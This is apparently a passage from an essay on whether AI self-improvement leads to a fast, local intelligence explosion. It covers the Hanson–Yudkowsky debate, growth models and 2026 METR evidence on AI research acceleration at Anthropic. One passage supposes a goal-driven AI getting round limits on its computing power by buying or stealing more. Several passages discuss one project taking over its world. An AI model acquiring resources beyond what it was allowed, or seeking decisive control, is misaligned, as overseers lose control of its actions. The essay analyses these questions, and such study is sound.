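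The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse. The team had the right technology years before almost everyone else and planned to use it to improve its own work. Yet in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small improvements before they are much use, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he did not blame the outcome on a missing insight.

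Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the most important part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to type and rearrange sentences, but the writer's brain still has to think of them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that the result would have been different if each mouse click had raised the user's IQ by a point.

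He also gave a numerical example for UberTool. In it, the outside world has a thousand times as many brains as the firm, and a productivity gain of 50 per cent leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. The firm ends up about 1.67 times as productive as it began, far too little to overtake the outside world. If every round brought another 50 per cent, the firm would overtake the outside world after 18 rounds, provided the outside world did not improve. Yudkowsky thought gains could continue like this only if the tool was itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the outside world's thinking.

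Hanson found it hard to believe that computers had done so little for the people who design computers, and asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. Engelbart's failure partly supports Hanson because it shows that a head start on self-improving tools can come to nothing. But it can't show what would happen if the tools did the inventing, because people did all the inventing in Engelbart's laboratory.

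### A few insights or a mass of knowledge

By early December Hanson thought the dispute depended on whether architecture or content matters more to an AI's improvement. The architecture of a mind is its basic design, and its content is the many separate things it has learned. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, a project that shares with others will gain it faster than one that works alone, and no project will get far ahead. If architecture matters most, one team with the right ideas could get far ahead of the others, but it would need many such ideas. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which Hanson thought was still far too little for a takeover.

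Yudkowsky's main evidence for the importance of architecture was the chimpanzee. Its brain has nearly the same areas as a human brain and about a quarter of the volume, yet chimpanzees have no science, however much experience they gather. He concluded that a fairly small change in design had made an enormous difference. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson explained the same facts by culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated over generations. Passing on knowledge brings little benefit until a species is good enough at it. On his account, humans have already crossed the one important threshold, and there is no reason to expect a string of others. Both explanations fit the evidence because it is a single case.

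Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from EURISKO. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found that reasonable and admired the result. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of what Cyc held was fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. He expected that a chess program would play as well as before, while Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that a person whose words were all swapped for random symbols could not hold a conversation either.

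If content mattered, it also mattered whether AIs could trade it. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult, because two AIs of different design that each learned about apples would in effect store their knowledge in different languages. AI researchers in 2008 did mostly start from scratch, which Hanson regarded as typical of a young technology. Early cars came in many designs, and an industry with common standards, suppliers and repair shops developed only later.

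Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality at Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided. Hanson observed that contrarians usually win such votes.

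### How their expectations fared

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Today's leading models are neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and other data. Hanson had dismissed a similar approach, calling it "pure fantasy" to think that one could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether he used neural networks and answering "I think emphatically not". He believed that researchers who did not understand intelligence had little reason to expect their methods to produce it, but neural networks worked without the deep theory he thought researchers needed.

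Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about architecture and content. Language models owe much of their ability to what people have written, which supports Hanson's claim that an AI would have to inherit large parts of human knowledge. But they absorb it through a general learning method rather than from entries typed in by hand, as in Cyc. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI copying what it needed from the internet, but only after a small team had found the crucial insights. Instead, many developers built systems that learned from internet text at around the same time, with similar designs. In 2011 Hanson remarked that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That remark has held up better than either man's picture of what those methods would be.

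Hanson restated his position in February 2013. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be something new. But dozens of new factors had come and gone over the past few million years, and growth had sped up sharply only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a FOOM unless there was some special reason to expect it. He described the three earlier jumps as a "useful, if weak" guide. This argument is more modest than the forecast of a doubling time and harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky answered that there is a special reason, since this factor changes the mind that does the inventing.

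The record up to late 2026 favours Hanson on locality. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose AI takes off before anyone notices. The leading developers are large, conspicuous companies, and Amodei describes the American ones as rarely more than a few months apart. Hanson's account predicts such small gaps where ideas leak and competitors build on similar designs. But only a few companies are at the front, fewer than in the broad economy of traders he described. The record also does not show what happens when an AI takes over its own development, since according to Anthropic no system can yet build its successor without people.

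In 2008 Hanson accepted the view of most older AI researchers that directly programming an AI was many decades from success, and he guessed that emulated brains would come first. AI has advanced much faster than that, and Amodei reports a further sharp acceleration in 2026, but it has not gone from weak to overwhelming in weeks. AI already does part of the work of improving AI, and so far the result is the kind of middle course that Yudkowsky thought improbable. However, his argument was about AI improving itself without people, and people are still involved.

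The speed and locality of a takeoff are separate questions, but speed affects locality. When a member of the Jane Street audience asked whether a faster takeoff was more likely to be local, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that it was, all else being equal. A project with a three-month lead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, eight times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. Hanson argued that all else need not be equal. If rivals copy each improvement within days, no project gains a three-month lead, however fast the whole field is moving.

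## Whether gains from self-improvement compound

How far one project can pull ahead of the rest depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. A system can invest in more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky mainly asked what the returns on this cognitive reinvestment are, and which past observations could rule out a given answer. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that the returns stay constant from round to round.

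### Fermi's pile

He began with a simpler process, the nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The outcome depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Its radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings, a 16,000-fold increase.

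The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without those neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return.

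Yudkowsky used the pile to set out three cases for AI, though he did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium:

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that work *w* brings an improvement of only log(*w*). A million units of work then yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those to the million raises the next yield by about 0.00001. Millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
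- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while millions of clever people reinvested their discoveries, and no single AI contributes much compared with all of them. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With prompt *k* far above 1, there is an explosion. The AI rewrites its software or gets hold of many more computers, and gains from this at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time the quick gains run out, it can design much better hardware.

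Yudkowsky first asked how fast a system could improve itself if it tried its hardest, leaving aside whether it would try. He accepted Omohundro's argument that most goals give a system a reason to become more capable, but he thought people could, with difficulty, design one that held back. If even the fastest rate of improvement is slow, there is little point in designing an AI that waits for its programmers to check each change.

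The drive to self-improve matters again once something limits growth, because an agent with a goal looks for a way round the obstacle. If it is short of computing power, it can write code that needs less, or buy or steal more. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor makes no such adjustment when an operator inserts a cadmium rod to absorb neutrons. A shortage therefore slows such an agent less than it would slow a passive process, as long as another route exists.

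### Evidence that fits no single curve

Computer chess provides evidence for both low and high returns. Multiplying a program's computing power by a given factor, without changing the program, adds only a constant number of points to its Elo rating, which is based on game results. Better software raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power.

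Chip research brought higher returns than extra hardware did in chess. Intel invested exponentially more in each generation of processors, but the processors' power also grew exponentially and doubled in less time than the investment did. Human evolution doesn't show sharply diminishing returns either. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Returns look lower in science as a whole. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

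Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases. They involve different investments: hardware for a fixed program, human researchers and money, or natural selection acting on brains. The choice of one as the precedent for AI therefore determines the prediction. He proposed modelling the causes instead, for example by treating a chess program's strength as a function of its computing power and the hours that programmers of a given ability had spent on it, but he left that work as an open problem.

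### The speed argument

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later exceeding it a billion times over, with no change of pace in between. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers produce Moore's law and faster engineers should therefore speed it up.

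If human engineers double the speed of computers in 18 months and then run on those computers themselves, each further doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Infinitely many doublings would then take 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this figure, and concluded only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can speed themselves up.

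The calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last, and that it takes nothing else. The first assumption is slightly wrong. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic study which found that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With that correction, the series adds up to 42 months instead of 36.

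The other assumption matters much more. If every new generation of chips also needed six months of building and testing that no amount of thinking could shorten, the doubling time could never fall below six months. Growth would still be very fast, but it would approach an ordinary exponential.

### The growth model

Recent work mostly considers improvements to software, which need no new factories. In the loop that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems. The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies to AI:

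growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power, and its growth rate is a percentage per year. *R* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

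If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* also doubles *R*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines *r* as 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of the software doubles the amount of research and makes ideas about 1.41 times as hard to find. Growth is therefore about 1.41 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If λ is still 1 but β is 2, each doubling makes ideas four times as hard to find, so growth is half as fast and the next doubling takes twice as long.

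| β, with λ = 1 | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

In the top row the equation reaches infinity after about 3.4 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this can happen only if the time needed to get from one system to its successor shrinks towards zero. If each step takes at least a month, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, for instance by doubling in one month, tripling in the next and quadrupling in the third, but it always stays finite. The model also describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but it does not quite model what Good had in mind.

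Estimating *r* requires knowing how fast AI software has improved and how much research that took. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, existing estimates of software progress rest on so little data that relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change them almost tenfold. Better training data may account for most of the progress. Much of the rest may come from a few innovations that help more when developers train larger models. If so, some of the progress credited to research comes from added computing power, and estimates of *r* that ignore this are too high.

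*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates a similar threshold in what it calls a very rough calibration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, and assumes that software becomes three times as efficient each year. Under these assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research more than 15 per cent more productive. Even if AI had made research four times as productive, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point. On those figures, acceleration was not self-sustaining over the period studied, but the effect of each point can change as AI takes over more of the research.

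### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim starts out so unlikely that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and he finds the published arguments weak. For example, Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

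He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the ones that are hard to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He thinks using AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. But the growth model already includes this effect as β, so the question is how large β is. For chips, the 18-fold rise in research effort corresponds to a β of only about 0.2, because computing power rose about three million-fold over the same period. Research productivity can fall a long way while *r* stays above 1. The estimates for AI software are too uncertain to show whether it is more like chips or more like drugs.

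He also objects that growth will run into physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. He compares AI with world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that any such growth must end, and claims only that it might first last for a while and cover a large range of capability. The remaining disagreement is about how far today's AI is from its limits, which neither side has measured.

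Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The chess figures support the objection less than they seem to, because every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This reply doesn't work for weather forecasts, but it does show that whether a gain is "linear" depends on the scale, as Chalmers found with his percentages.

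### Computing power for experiments

Growth can also stall because one part of the process fails to speed up. In Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of a task becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole task is only ten times faster. In AI research, experiments are the part most likely to lag, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and that takes computing power however quickly they think.

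Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46 per cent. With the same computing power, a hundred times the labour would make progress about 13 times as fast. In a July 2026 note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Thomas Kwa similarly guessed that AI would have to make individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research.

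This has a large effect on *r*. On a fixed stock of chips, the exponent on labour replaces λ. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.55 reduces *r* from 2 to 1.1. Each doubling then takes 97 per cent as long as the last instead of 71 per cent, and ten doublings take 8.6 years instead of 3.3. If labour can't make up for missing experiments even this much, acceleration stops sooner. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer of them. This helps most if small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave.

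### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

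Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

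Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if the overall pace has doubled, software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times, because capability also depends on the computing power used for training. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

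Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for *training* did not explain it. Tadepalli points to the computing power used for *experiments*, which Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand as its researchers became more productive. Counting that expansion separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

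Revenue creates another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money and that money pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies apart from Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Each round of this loop takes a long time because it depends on customers, investors and factories.

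### Why faster progress doesn't prove compounding

Even if AI had caused all of the acceleration, the gains might not compound. When AI takes over research, progress speeds up at first whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is below 1, the pace then falls with each doubling as ideas become harder to find. If gains compounded, doubling times would keep shrinking even while spending and computing power grew no faster than before. Cotra notes that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the new pace, because each further gain takes more work. A doubled pace that lasted for years without faster growth in computing power would therefore be good evidence of strong feedback. One year in which revenue and computing power also rose quickly is much weaker evidence.

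METR's time horizons provide a longer record. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR had earlier estimated that it doubled every seven months. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time had roughly halved, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks. The post forecast slower growth once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon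 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it is not by itself a sign that the gains compound.

Most of the time-horizon tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much of research doesn't. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. If AI speeds up coding but not the choice of what to investigate, that choice will limit the pace of research.

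Slow adoption of AI could also limit self-improvement, since hospitals, firms and governments may have to reorganise before they benefit much from it. An AI company that uses its own models for research has far fewer people to persuade, so slow adoption elsewhere would hold it back mainly by limiting the revenue that pays for its chips.
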